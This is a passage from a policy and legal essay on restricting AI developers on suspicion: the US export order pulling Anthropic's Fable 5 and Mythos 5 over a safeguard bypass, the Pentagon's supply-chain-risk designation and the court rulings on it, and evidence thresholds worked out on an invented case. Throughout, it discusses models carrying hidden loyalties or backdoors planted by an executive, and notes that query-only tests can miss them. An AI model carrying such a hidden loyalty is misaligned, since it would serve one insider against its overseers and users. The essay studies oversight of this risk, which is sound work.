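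### What officials knew and what they disclosed

eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington* (2026) reports that the White House asked the NSA to check Amazon's findings, and that the NSA concluded that users could remove the safeguards. Officials cited this review as "proof" in their calls with Amodei. Jassy had raised the matter only on Thursday, so the NSA had less than a day for its review. None of these accounts explains what the NSA tested, or whether it compared Fable 5 with other models.

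Officials may also have suspected that a China-linked group had already used Mythos, according to a source cited in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026). Albergotti could not establish how they had learned this or which group it was, and Anthropic said that the White House never mentioned it. Outsiders couldn't tell whether the government had good evidence of a Chinese break-in, which would have been a much stronger reason to act than Amazon's report, or only a rumour, which would have added almost nothing.

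Lutnick gave another reason in his letter, according to the Reuters report *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* in the Miami Herald. He wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get the models. He threatened criminal and civil penalties for disobedience but gave no specific details of the danger.

The same evening, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* said that the government had offered only verbal evidence, though the company had seen a report that it believed was behind the order. Anthropic called the bypass narrow and said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same things without a bypass. It argued that if a narrow bypass were enough for a recall, no frontier company could release anything. It accepted that the government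 should be able to block unsafe models, under a law with a fair and transparent process.

Anthropic had an interest in saying this, but independent experts mostly agreed. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and had read Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it. On 14 June, about 80 security executives and researchers asked Lutnick to lift the restrictions. In their letter, which Bracy quotes in *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*, they called Anthropic's models "quite good" at finding flaws but "not uniquely good". They argued that the order had taken the best tools away from defenders while Chinese models were only months behind. Anthropic later tested eight other models, including much weaker ones, and all of them could reproduce the most serious result in Amazon's report.

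Nobody disputed that the bypass existed, so the allegation had a high probability of being true. People disagreed about how much harm a shutdown would prevent. Suppose withdrawing a popular public model does 40 units of harm, and the bypass would otherwise let attackers do 60 units of damage. The threshold for withdrawing the model is then 40%. If attackers could do nine-tenths of that damage with other companies' models, the shutdown prevents only 6 units and the threshold rises to 87%. Officials who asked only whether Amazon was right missed the more important question of how much an attacker would gain from the bypass.

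Their caution was understandable on the Friday afternoon. Anthropic itself had said that models of this class were too dangerous for general release without safeguards, and nobody could be sure that a narrow bypass wouldn't lead to a wider one. These were decent reasons to restrict some of Fable 5's functions for a few days while somebody ran the same test on competing models, but they didn't justify a worldwide order with no end date.

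### An export letter as an off switch

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which the Commerce Department sends to tell one company privately that it needs a licence for certain exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the department has sent such letters fairly often to sellers of chips and chip-making equipment for China. They usually concern particular buyers. The government doesn't publish them, but Bloomberg revealed the text of this one four days later.

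The letter relied on two powers. One lets the department require a licence when there is an "unacceptable risk" that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries. The other, from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used the second power before. Whether a risk is "unacceptable" depends on both how likely the harm is and how bad it would be, and the official decides what is acceptable.

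The bigger legal problem was whether using a model counts as exporting it. A customer abroad types a question and gets an answer but never receives the model's weights. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that treated remote use of software as outside export control. Congress was also considering a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that existing law did not cover it. The law firm found no precedent for applying the military intelligence rule to every foreigner.

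Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the department's best reply, that a competitor can copy much of a model's ability by asking it huge numbers of questions and training on the answers. Anthropic has itself complained that Chinese companies do this. But under the same rules, giving a finished program to a foreigner in the United States isn't an export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. So the possibility of copying alone probably isn't enough to make access to a model an export. A customer, Legion LegalTech, sued on these grounds on 23 June, and the government lifted the controls a week later.

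An is-informed letter is also quick because few people have to agree to it. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed this one and didn't need to. He said it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026). When members asked whether his bureau had done that evaluation, he said such work belonged to another part of the department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models.

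### How the controls ended

Anthropic's engineers met officials in Washington on 15 June, but by the next day the talks had reached an impasse. On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick a letter with twelve questions (Office of Representative Liccardo, 2026). They asked what standard of evidence the department had applied, whether it had tested other models in the same way, and what would persuade it to lift the order, all of which an order should state.

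On 26 June, Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and agencies, but Fable 5 remained unavailable. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports. Four days later he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 was available again on 1 July.

By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported method more than 99% of the time, according to the company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The filter also blocked harmless programming requests more often. In return for the reversal, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks in its models, report malicious activity and work with the government on rules for future releases. *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026) quotes Lutnick's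 warning that the department could reimpose the controls "should circumstances change" or if Anthropic broke its commitments.

This settlement did not establish whether the shutdown was a false alarm. A US official told Axios that CAISI and the NSA had found Anthropic's first changes inadequate. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The test results might resolve this disagreement, but on 26 June the Office of Senator Budd (2026) released a letter about reports that someone had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings.

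The harms are easier to see. Customers around the world lost access to a product for nearly three weeks. According to a member of parliament, British hospitals had been trying it out. Defense One (2026) reported that some of the NSA's own analysts learned they would lose Mythos too. In October, Anthropic warned prospective shareholders that it could lose revenue and customers because of government actions (Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026)). The company could also no longer be sure that an official wouldn't switch off its next model over a weekend. Kessler seemed to regard this uncertainty as useful, since he told Congress that companies now knew about the "tools at our disposal".

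An open-ended order is worrying if the official who issues it may be the one seeking too much power. The official can keep it in force until the company promises something, which may have little to do with the original evidence. Anthropic's promises look fairly sensible, and it had been giving the government early access to models for nearly two years. But a less scrupulous official could have used the same letter to ask for something much worse.

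### A regulator that waited: the Boeing 737 MAX

In March 2019, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) left the Boeing 737 MAX in service for two days after other countries had begun to ground it. Two of the aircraft had crashed within five months.

| Date | What regulators knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 7 November 2018 | A MAX flown by Indonesia's Lion Air had crashed on 29 October, killing 189 people. A faulty sensor could make the plane push its own nose down. | The FAA ordered airlines to add instructions for pilots to the flight manual. |
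| 3 December 2018 | An internal FAA analysis estimated about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime without a fix. | The FAA let the planes fly while Boeing worked on new software. |
| 11 March 2019 | A MAX flown by Ethiopian Airlines had crashed the day before, killing 157 people. It too was new and had just taken off. Nobody knew the cause. | China and Indonesia grounded the MAX. The FAA said it had no data that would justify action. |
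| 12 March 2019 | Very little more. | The European Union and Britain grounded it. The FAA still saw no basis for doing so. |
| 13 March 2019 | Satellite data showed that the two flights had followed similar paths, and wreckage suggested that the tail had been set to push the nose down. | Canada grounded the MAX, and the FAA followed that afternoon. |

The FAA had a reasonable case for waiting to ground the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, though people often cite the delay as a failure of nerve. Its acting head, Daniel Elwell, said that no other authority had given it data that called for a grounding. Dozens of regulators who have read the same news reports don't provide independent evidence, so each new grounding gave the FAA little evidence about the cause of the crash.

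A rough calculation suggests that those two days added a fairly small risk. Suppose the fault would have brought down another MAX somewhere in the world within 100 days. Two more days of flying then carried about a 2% chance of a crash. American airlines had less than a fifth of the fleet, so their share of that risk was about 0.4%, or less than one expected death on a plane with 150 people aboard. The FAA couldn't know that better data would arrive so soon, and it would have done better to ground the planes on the Monday. But its worst decision was probably the one in December, three months before the second crash, when it had an estimate of 15 more crashes and relied on instructions to pilots.

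The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX also shows why some restrictions shouldn't expire on a fixed date. By the end of March 2019, investigators had strong evidence of a lethal fault. The FAA kept the plane grounded for 20 months, until Boeing had changed the software and airlines could retrain their pilots. An expiry date makes sense while a restriction rests on suspicion, but once there is strong evidence of a fault, the restriction should last until someone fixes it.

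The comparison with AI developers is limited. Two crashed aircraft are public, undeniable evidence, whereas the engineer in the invented case has two screenshots of something that may never have happened. Also, nobody in March 2019 thought that Boeing's leaders wanted to seize power. But as with AI developers, the regulator depended on the company for its facts. Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the software that pushed the planes' noses down.

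### A restriction that ends by itself

American securities law sets a time limit on one kind of emergency order. The SEC, the markets regulator, can suspend all trading in a company's shares for up to ten business days if it believes that the public interest and the protection of investors require it. It doesn't have to prove wrongdoing or warn the company, but it publishes a short order giving its reasons. The suspension ends automatically when the period expires.

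In March 2020, for example, investors who wanted to buy shares in the video-call company Zoom were buying Zoom Technologies, a tiny and apparently dormant company with the stock symbol ZOOM. The SEC suspended trading in Zoom Technologies from 26 March to 8 April, saying that people seemed to be confusing the two companies and that Zoom Technologies had published nothing about its business since 2015. Both facts were easy to check, and the SEC didn't have to accuse anybody of fraud.

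The SEC used to get around the time limit by renewing its suspensions. From November 1973 to January 1975, it suspended trading in a company called Canadian Javelin by issuing one ten-day order after another. Samuel Sloan, a shareholder, challenged the orders, and in *SEC v. Sloan* (1978) the Supreme Court ruled that the SEC could not keep extending a suspension on the basis of the same circumstances. To suspend trading for longer, it had to use a different power that required notice and a hearing.

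Even a short suspension can do lasting damage. After a trading suspension, a broker must review the company's information again before quoting prices for many small companies whose shares don't trade on an exchange, and normal trading in some of these shares never resumes. Similarly, a developer's customers may have moved to a competitor by the time a ten-day restriction ends. A time limit therefore doesn't justify acting on just any rumour, but it limits how much an official can gain by prolonging a weak case.

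Lutnick's letter was about as quick as the SEC's order and required about as little proof, but it had no end date. It would be sensible for restrictions to end sooner when there are fewer checks before they start.

### Rules for a temporary restriction

A restriction imposed on suspicion should be narrow, and whoever imposes it should judge its scope by its effects. The June order formally left every American free to use Fable 5, but in practice nobody could. Anthropic could have explained this in a ten-minute conversation before the letter was sent, although Lutnick's remark to Amodei suggests that the conversation would have made no difference. Including Mythos 5 was also odd if the bypass was the reason, because Mythos 5 already lacked many of Fable 5's safeguards and only vetted organisations had it. Doubts about who had access would explain it better, but the government could have asked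 Anthropic to remove one customer, as it had with the telecoms company.

In the invented case, a narrow order would cover the restricted training job, the model it produced and anything trained on that model's output. It would leave the company's existing products alone unless the reviewer found the same data in them. It would also miss any second training run the chief executive had under another name, so the reviewer should be able to widen the order quickly after finding a specific link.

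The order should have an expiry date based on how long the review needs. If the reviewers expect to inspect the training data and the messages within a week, the restriction could last seven days. A three-day limit would mostly encourage the company to stall until the order expired, while a three-month limit would give everyone less reason to finish the review quickly.

The intervener should also state its reasons and what would end the restriction. In June, the public heard about a bypass, a Chinese intruder and foreign military intelligence, and each called for a different remedy. A better filter, for example, would not stop an intruder who already has an account. In the invented case, the intervener can't describe the screenshots without exposing the engineer. But it could write that it has reason to suspect a restricted job gave the model a hidden behaviour, and that it will lift the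 freeze if a reviewer traces the job to an approved experiment. A judge or the reviewer could hold the full evidence in confidence.

Renewal should require stronger evidence than the original order did. The passage of a week doesn't remove the danger, but a week of unsuccessful searching is evidence against the allegation. Suppose reports from the engineer and the data specialist together put the probability of a plot at 45%, and the reviewers then get full access for a week. If the plot is real, they have a 70% chance of finding something that supports the allegation. If it isn't, they have a 5% chance of finding something that wrongly appears to support it. If they find nothing, the probability falls to about 21%. That is below the 29% needed to restrict the model for another week, so the two reports are no longer enough to justify a restriction.

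If the company kept the reviewers out, they have learned nothing that clears it, so the probability of misuse is still at least 45% and the intervener can renew the restriction. This removes most of the company's incentive to stall until the restriction expires. Each extension should still be harder to obtain than the last, because the harm grows as customers and staff start to leave. If the second week did 4 units of harm instead of 2, its threshold would be 44%, and the two reports would only just be enough.

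Under such a rule, a seven-day order on Fable 5 would have required Lutnick to show by 19 June that the bypass gave attackers something they couldn't get elsewhere, or let the model return with whatever filter Anthropic had ready. If the first fixes weren't good enough, that could have been a fair reason to renew the order, but officials would have had to show somebody the test results.

Compensation is the hardest rule to get right. A wrongly restricted developer usually bears the whole loss, so officials have little financial reason to be careful. But if the agency had to pay compensation from its own budget, it would rarely act, because it would pay for every false alarm and receive nothing for a plot it prevented. A central public fund would be better. The US Department of Agriculture pays poultry farmers for birds it orders them to destroy during avian flu outbreaks, partly so that farmers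 will report sick birds promptly. AI companies might similarly be more open about flaws if reporting one didn't risk an uncompensated shutdown. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned after the June order that it could make laboratories less candid with the government.

The fund shouldn't pay a company that obstructed the review. It should probably cover only direct losses, such as refunds and idle computers, because lost market share would be too easy to exaggerate. The fund also needs a clear test for whether a restriction was a mistake. Anthropic might have received nothing in June, since the bypass was real even if it was harmless. Specific written reasons would help, because a tribunal can test a claim like "attackers gain an ability they can't get elsewhere" much more easily than a general appeal to "national security".

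### One training run, one executive or one public model

In the invented case, the intervener could remove the chief executive's access to the training systems, freeze the suspect run, or withdraw a model that the public already uses. The figures below are also made up. Each is for a step lasting one week during the review, and includes only what that step adds to the one above it.

| Step for one week | Harm if the allegation is false | Loss averted that week if it is true | Threshold | Justified by the engineer alone (9%)? | Justified by both reports (45%)? |
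|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quietly suspend the chief executive's access | 0.2 | 3 | about 6% | Yes | Yes |
| Freeze the suspect training run | 2 | 5 | about 29% | No | Yes |
| Withdraw a public model | 40 | 5 | about 89% | No | No |

Suspending a chief executive's access does little harm because he seldom needs to start training jobs or copy weights himself, and he can go on running the company. The board could reduce the harm further by requiring every senior executive to get a second person's approval for such actions, since this accuses nobody. But suspending his access may not prevent misuse, because he may already have given instructions that a loyal subordinate can carry out.

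The threshold is low only if the suspension stays private. If the news became public and did 10 units of harm to the accused and the company, the threshold would rise from 6% to 77%, and even both reports together would fall well short of it. A board that wants to act on the engineer's word alone should change the accused's permissions without announcing it publicly.

Freezing the run is more disruptive but easy to reverse, because engineers can resume from the last checkpoint and lose perhaps a few hours of work. The computers can do other jobs in the meantime, so the main loss is time, which matters more if a competitor is close behind or if the frozen run is the company's next flagship model. For a small side project, the harm from a freeze might be 0.5 units, and the threshold would fall to about 9%, which the engineer's report would just meet.

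Withdrawing a public model does the most harm and, in this case, the least good, because the suspect model isn't on sale yet. If the reviewers found the loyalty data in the public model too, the loss averted in a week might rise from 5 to 40 units, and the threshold would fall to 50%. But by then the evidence would be far stronger than two reports. The company could also go back to an older model while it investigated. When Fable 5 became unavailable, Anthropic's older models stayed online, which presumably reduced the harm.

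So the June order was the kind of restriction that should need the most proof, but the government imposed it after a check that took less than a day. An export letter would also work poorly in the invented case. It could probably stop foreign employees from working with the suspect model's weights, since direct access to weights counts as an export, according to Harvard Law Review. But an American chief executive and his American colleagues could still finish the training run, and fewer people would be there to notice.

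## Must the accused company be heard first?

US law normally requires the government to tell a company about an accusation and let it respond before imposing a serious penalty. The main exception is for emergencies in which the warning would do harm. In 2026 two federal courts applied these rules to the Pentagon's decision to label Anthropic a security risk and reached opposite results, partly because they were answering different questions. The Pentagon said it feared that Anthropic might covertly change its model, though nobody in either case alleged that the company's leaders were plotting to use their models to take power. That fear is closer to the invented case than the worry about outside hackers behind the June export order.

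### The Pentagon's decision

The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the relationship broke down. Anthropic's terms prohibited using the models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for a new term allowing "all lawful uses", and Anthropic would not give up those two limits.

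On 24 February 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, gave Dario Amodei three days to agree. If Amodei did not, Hegseth would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, which shuts a supplier out of defence work, or might use emergency powers to compel the company to supply Claude without limits. Anthropic publicly refused on 26 February.

The next afternoon, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation on social media, called the decision "final," and forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military.

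Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating the contract, then wrote a four-page memorandum dated 2 March, and Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. Anthropic received a letter about the designation the next day, but did not see the memorandum until after it sued on 9 March.

### The fear and the evidence for it

Michael's main fear was that Anthropic might "disable its technology" or change Claude's behaviour during a military operation if it thought the Pentagon had crossed one of the company's limits. He also wrote that the model could contain "hidden biases or backdoors". That is fairly close to an allegation of secret loyalty, but Michael was predicting what Anthropic might do, and no insider had reported that it had done so.

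The main fear, that Anthropic would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation, was mistaken. Once Claude is running on the Pentagon's systems, Anthropic can't access it, alter it, switch it off or see what users type. The model doesn't change by itself either. To update it, Anthropic has to train a complete replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before the Pentagon decides whether to install it. The government disputed none of this in the California case. Michael told the court on 17 March that such interference was "reasonably likely", but his second statement, a week later, discussed only the risk from updates.

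He also cited a conversation in which an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. But Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic did not object to that use.

Michael could have asked about the off switch by email. He and Amodei wrote to each other from early December until 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally designated the company a threat to national security. Michael said that day that they were "very close" to a deal.

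The fear about updates is harder to dismiss. Judge Rita Lin, who decided the California case, relied on unchallenged evidence that the Pentagon's tests would catch a harmful change in a new version. That may be too optimistic, because tests limited to queries often missed a narrow hidden loyalty in Lamerton and Roger's experiments. The Pentagon might have had a reasonable point if it had offered any evidence. But the same concern applies to every developer, and the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other company's.

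### The due process test

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the federal government from taking away liberty or property without due process of law. A company that claims it was owed a hearing must first show that it lost something the amendment protects. Under the "stigma-plus" doctrine, damage to its reputation counts only if the company also lost a legal right. Lin applied the doctrine and found that Anthropic had lost its right to compete for federal work.

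Courts then use a balancing test from Mathews v. Eldridge (1976), in which the Supreme Court allowed the government to stop a man's disability payments before giving him a full hearing. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California applied it to Anthropic as follows:

- The interest at stake was large. Anthropic estimated that the government's actions would cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026, besides the harm to its name.
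- The risk of error was serious, because the designation rested on a misunderstanding of how Claude works.
- More safeguards would have been valuable, since Anthropic could easily have cleared up the misunderstanding if anyone had shown it the memorandum.
- The burden on the government would have been small. National security is a weighty interest, but officials had shown no urgency that would justify skipping the hearing.

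Deciding whether to hear the company first is similar to setting a threshold of proof. A hearing is worthwhile if the harm it is expected to prevent by correcting mistakes outweighs the effort and risk of holding it.

The matter was fairly clearly not urgent. Trump and Hegseth had given the military six months to stop using Claude, the Pentagon controlled when it would install any new version, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. Secrecy didn't prevent the government from hearing the company first either, because the government later filed its entire record on the public docket.

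Hegseth's ultimatum did not give Anthropic notice of the claim it needed to answer, which was officials' belief that the company could switch Claude off during a battle. The ultimatum stated what the penalty would be and that the Pentagon disliked Anthropic's contract terms.

Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found no "articulable basis" for believing that the company would sabotage its model. That standard is low, similar to the FBI's test for opening a full investigation, so the government lost even though the court did not demand strong proof. She also found that officials had violated Anthropic's right to free speech by punishing it for criticising them. She found too that Hegseth had never explained to Congress which milder measures he had considered, although the statute required him to.

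### Why the appeals court in Washington ruled differently

Hegseth had acted under two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge those actions in different courts. Lin's case concerned section 3252 of the laws on the armed forces. The other statute, section 4713 of the laws on public contracts, comes from a 2018 act on the security of federal purchasing. Challenges to actions under it go straight to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

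Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to suspend the section 4713 designation until the court had decided the case. Three judges refused in an order of 8 April, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), without deciding whether the designation was lawful. To get a suspension, Anthropic had to show that it was likely to win the case, that it would suffer irreparable harm in the meantime, and that a suspension would serve the public interest.

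The judges accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, because it could not recover its losses from the government even if it won. But they saw this as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", and noted some evidence that the publicity had been good for business. A suspension, however, would force the military to keep dealing with a supplier it didn't want during an active conflict. They thought the balance of harms favoured the government, so they refused the suspension and sped up the case instead.

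Five weeks after the designation, the court also told both sides to explain whether, and how, Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivering them. Michael had never asked Anthropic this question.

The difference in timing explains only part of the disagreement. Lin's order of 26 March was also interim, but it favoured Anthropic. A preliminary injunction required her to consider who was likely to win, which the D.C. Circuit judges chose not to do. Her case also covered the ban across all federal agencies and the ban on contractors' unrelated business, neither of which was before the D.C. Circuit. Her order left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude by any lawful means, so it didn't force the military to keep an unwanted supplier.

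The burden of proof also shifted during the California case. At the final stage, Anthropic had to show that there was no real dispute about the facts. Once Anthropic had shown that its speech was a substantial reason for the punishment, the government had to prove that it would have imposed the same punishment without the criticism. The government also had to justify acting before a hearing. In Washington in April, the burden stayed on Anthropic throughout.

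### The September ruling

On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit's final ruling in the same case, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), upheld the designation by two votes to one. Much of the ruling depended on a few words in the statutes. Section 3252 defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system. Section 4713 covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its function, among other things.

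The majority held that section 4713 requires no bad motive. Anthropic trains limits into Claude, and these had sometimes stopped it from doing what government users asked. Contractual limits had also caused a dispute during an overseas operation. On the majority's reading, the government hardly needed to prove anything, since Anthropic openly says that it restricts its models. Lin had asked whether there was reason to expect sabotage, while the D.C. Circuit asked whether the company could limit what its product did for the Pentagon.

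Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the words around "manipulate", such as "sabotage", pointed to deliberate deception. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes her warning that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. CCIA, a trade group that had supported Anthropic in court, makes a similar complaint in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). Henderson's reading seems better suited to judging allegations of secret misconduct, because a company that announces its limits gives customers the chance to buy elsewhere.

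Section 4713 normally requires notice and a chance to respond before a designation. An agency may delay both if an urgent national security interest requires immediate action, but it must provide them as soon as practicable afterwards. According to Bot Mutiny, the majority held that any mistake in claiming urgency was harmless. The Pentagon had sent Anthropic its supporting material on 19 March, Anthropic had replied, and Hegseth had refused on 3 June to change his mind. The majority also held that a hearing afterwards was constitutional because of the need to move quickly. According to CCIA, Henderson's dissent dealt only with the definition of a supply chain risk.

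The argument about harmlessness is worrying because an agency could skip the hearing, reject the company's objections three months later, and then cite that rejection as evidence that an earlier hearing would have changed nothing. MLex's *Anthropic says DOD 'decision' can't substitute for pre-decisional process* (2026) summarises Anthropic's July filing, which had already objected that the June decision could not repair the original one. Lin rejected a similar claim of harmless error because Hegseth's commitment to his decision didn't prove that fuller information would have left it unchanged. An official who has publicly called his decision final is also poorly placed to hear an appeal against it.

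| | D.C. Circuit, 8 April | California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Section 4713 | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
| Question | Should the designation stop during the case? | Were the government's actions lawful? | Was the designation lawful? |
| Main reason for the result | The harms favoured the government | No basis to expect sabotage, and no urgency | The law covers openly imposed limits, and a later hearing was enough |
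| Winner | Government | Anthropic, on nearly all claims | Government |

The two final rulings are compatible. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower statute, so one designation is gone and the other remains. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, arguing that the majority had given the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

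### When notice may come afterwards

An asset freeze is the standard example of an action the government can lawfully take without warning. If the Treasury told a suspected terrorist group that it planned to freeze the group's bank accounts next week, the group would empty them first. In Al Haramain Islamic Foundation v. Treasury (2012), a federal appeals court accepted this reason for freezing an Oregon charity's money without warning.

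In two Supreme Court cases, whether the government had to warn an owner before seizing property depended largely on what the owner could do with the warning. In 1974 the Court let Puerto Rico seize a yacht used to carry marijuana without first telling its owner, because somebody could have sailed it away. In 1993 it held that the government should normally give notice before seizing a house, since a house can't be moved out of reach.

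A third case, FDIC v. Mallen (1988), is closer to the suspension of a chief executive. Bank regulators had suspended a bank's president without a hearing after a grand jury charged him with making false statements. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the suspension, even though the law allowed up to 90 days for a hearing and a decision. But the grand jury had already found probable cause, so somebody other than the regulator had examined the evidence, which is not the case when an allegation rests on two screenshots.

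Each of these exceptions rests on a specific reason to think that a warning would do damage. A general appeal to national security is a weaker justification. In August 2026, five weeks before it ruled against Anthropic, the D.C. Circuit held that the Pentagon should have given notice to Hesai, which it had publicly listed as a Chinese military company. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, that case and earlier ones require the government to disclose its unclassified evidence and accept at least a written reply before acting, unless it shows a particular need for urgency. It is hard to see why Anthropic's case was more urgent than Hesai's, since the Pentagon was going to keep using Claude for months.

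### Would a warning help the chief executive?

In the hypothetical case, the reason to act without warning is that a guilty chief executive could use the notice to destroy evidence or finish the training run early, but if he is innocent, hearing him first might clear him in an hour.

Let r be the chance that a hearing would expose a false allegation as false, and let w be the loss from the warning and the delay if the allegation is true. As before, p is the probability that it is true and c is the harm of the step if it isn't. The intervener should hear the company first when

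(1 − p)·r·c > p·w

Suppose that both witnesses have come forward, so p is 45%, that a hearing takes two days to arrange, and that r is 60%. Before anyone has secured the evidence, a guilty chief executive who gets a warning has a 50% chance of doing 20 units of damage, so w is 10. After the reviewer has copied the records and the board has suspended his access, he could perhaps still do 1 unit of damage through loyal subordinates. Two days of the usual weekly loss of 5 units would add about 1.4, so w falls to 2.4.

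| Step | Harm if false (c) | Expected saving from hearing first | Expected cost of hearing first | Better order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the records and suspend his access | 0.3 | 0.1 | 4.5 | Act first |
| Freeze the suspect run for a week | 2 | 0.7 | 1.1 | Act first, then hear him |
| Withdraw a public model for a week | 40 | 13 | 1.1 | Hear the company first |

The result for the first step is very secure. Even at 9%, the figure based on the engineer's word alone, a hearing beforehand would save about 0.2 units and lose 0.9.

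Whether to hold a hearing before a freeze is a closer decision, but a hearing soon afterwards is nearly as good. If the intervener froze the run on Monday and held the hearing on Wednesday, an innocent company that cleared itself would lose two days instead of seven. It would keep about 70% of the benefit of a hearing beforehand, and the chief executive would get no warning of the freeze.

The intervener shouldn't withdraw a public model anyway when the allegation is only 45% likely to be true. If it is considering doing so, it should talk to the company first. Acting before hearing the company could be better if the danger is known and spreading. For example, if reviewers had found the loyalty data in the public model, the allegation might be 80% likely to be true, and each week's delay might cause 40 units of harm. Hearing the company first would then prevent about 5 units of harm but cause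 about 10.

Hearing the company also doesn't require warning its chief executive. The Pentagon got a technical fact wrong, and any senior Anthropic engineer could have corrected it. In the invented case, a government intervener could quietly ask an uninvolved director whether the board had approved any hidden-loyalty experiments. This might settle an innocent case within hours, but it is risky if the director is the chief executive's friend. The due process clause binds only the government, so a board that wants to suspend the chief executive's access doesn't owe him a constitutional hearing, though his contract may promise him one.

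### Three compromises

The simplest compromise is to issue an order without notifying the company first, then hold a hearing soon after. US federal courts already do this with temporary restraining orders. The applicant must provide a sworn statement of specific facts showing that irreparable harm would happen before the other side could be heard, and its lawyer must explain in writing why the court should not require notice. The order lasts at most 14 days unless the judge extends it for good reason or the other side agrees to an extension. The company can ask the judge to lift the order after giving the applicant two days' notice.

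This would suit a freeze on the suspect training run, provided that the hearing considers the decision afresh. A judge, or at least an official who did not issue the order, should conduct it, and the intervener should still have to justify the freeze. Otherwise the company could have to ask the official who ordered the freeze to admit a mistake, as Anthropic had to ask Hegseth in June to admit that he had been wrong in March. A 90-day wait, which was acceptable for a bank president, would be much too long here. A freeze that does 2 units of harm a week would do about 26 units in that time, even if the weekly harm didn't grow.

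A second compromise is to show secret evidence to a lawyer with a security clearance who may not reveal it to the client. Britain has used these lawyers, called special advocates, in immigration and terrorism cases since the late 1990s. They can test whether a source is reliable or a document is genuine. But after seeing the secret material, they normally can't discuss the case with the client without permission, so they may never learn of an innocent explanation the client could have given. In 2009 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled that a suspect under a control order must be told enough about the allegations to give the advocate effective instructions.

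The secret in the invented case is mostly the engineer's identity. A cleared lawyer could learn it and challenge the engineer's reliability without telling the company who had complained. But the lawyer couldn't easily find out why someone had restricted the training job, because asking about that job would point to the few people who could open it. A new clearance can also take months, so an agency would need a list of cleared lawyers who understand AI before it received any allegation.

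Disclosing the unclassified grounds is the easiest of the three and would have helped most in Anthropic's case. In Ralls v. Committee on Foreign Investment (2014), the D.C. Circuit held that a Chinese-owned company should have seen the unclassified evidence, though not the classified evidence, before the president ordered it to sell wind farms near a US Navy site. The disclosure has to include the actual suspicion. The charity in Al Haramain received only some of the reasons for the Treasury's action and had to guess at the rest. The court held that this violated due process, but found the error harmless because the Treasury had enough other evidence.

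For the engineer's report, the short statement of reasons that should accompany any temporary restriction would give the company enough information to respond, if it also mentioned the suspected loyalty to a senior executive. The intervener should send it only once the records are safe. If only one restricted job had run in the past six months, even this statement might reveal who the engineer is, so the intervener should first give the details to a cleared lawyer.

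## Who should decide, and whom must the evidence convince?

A body that intervenes can meet its own standard of proof and still fail, because other people have to go along with its decision. A board that dismisses a chief executive needs engineers to keep working, investors to keep funding the company, and a successor to take the job. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and took him back five days later. The directors had not accused him of misusing models or plotting to seize power, so the case mainly shows how staff and investors react to an accusation they can't check.

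### What OpenAI's directors knew

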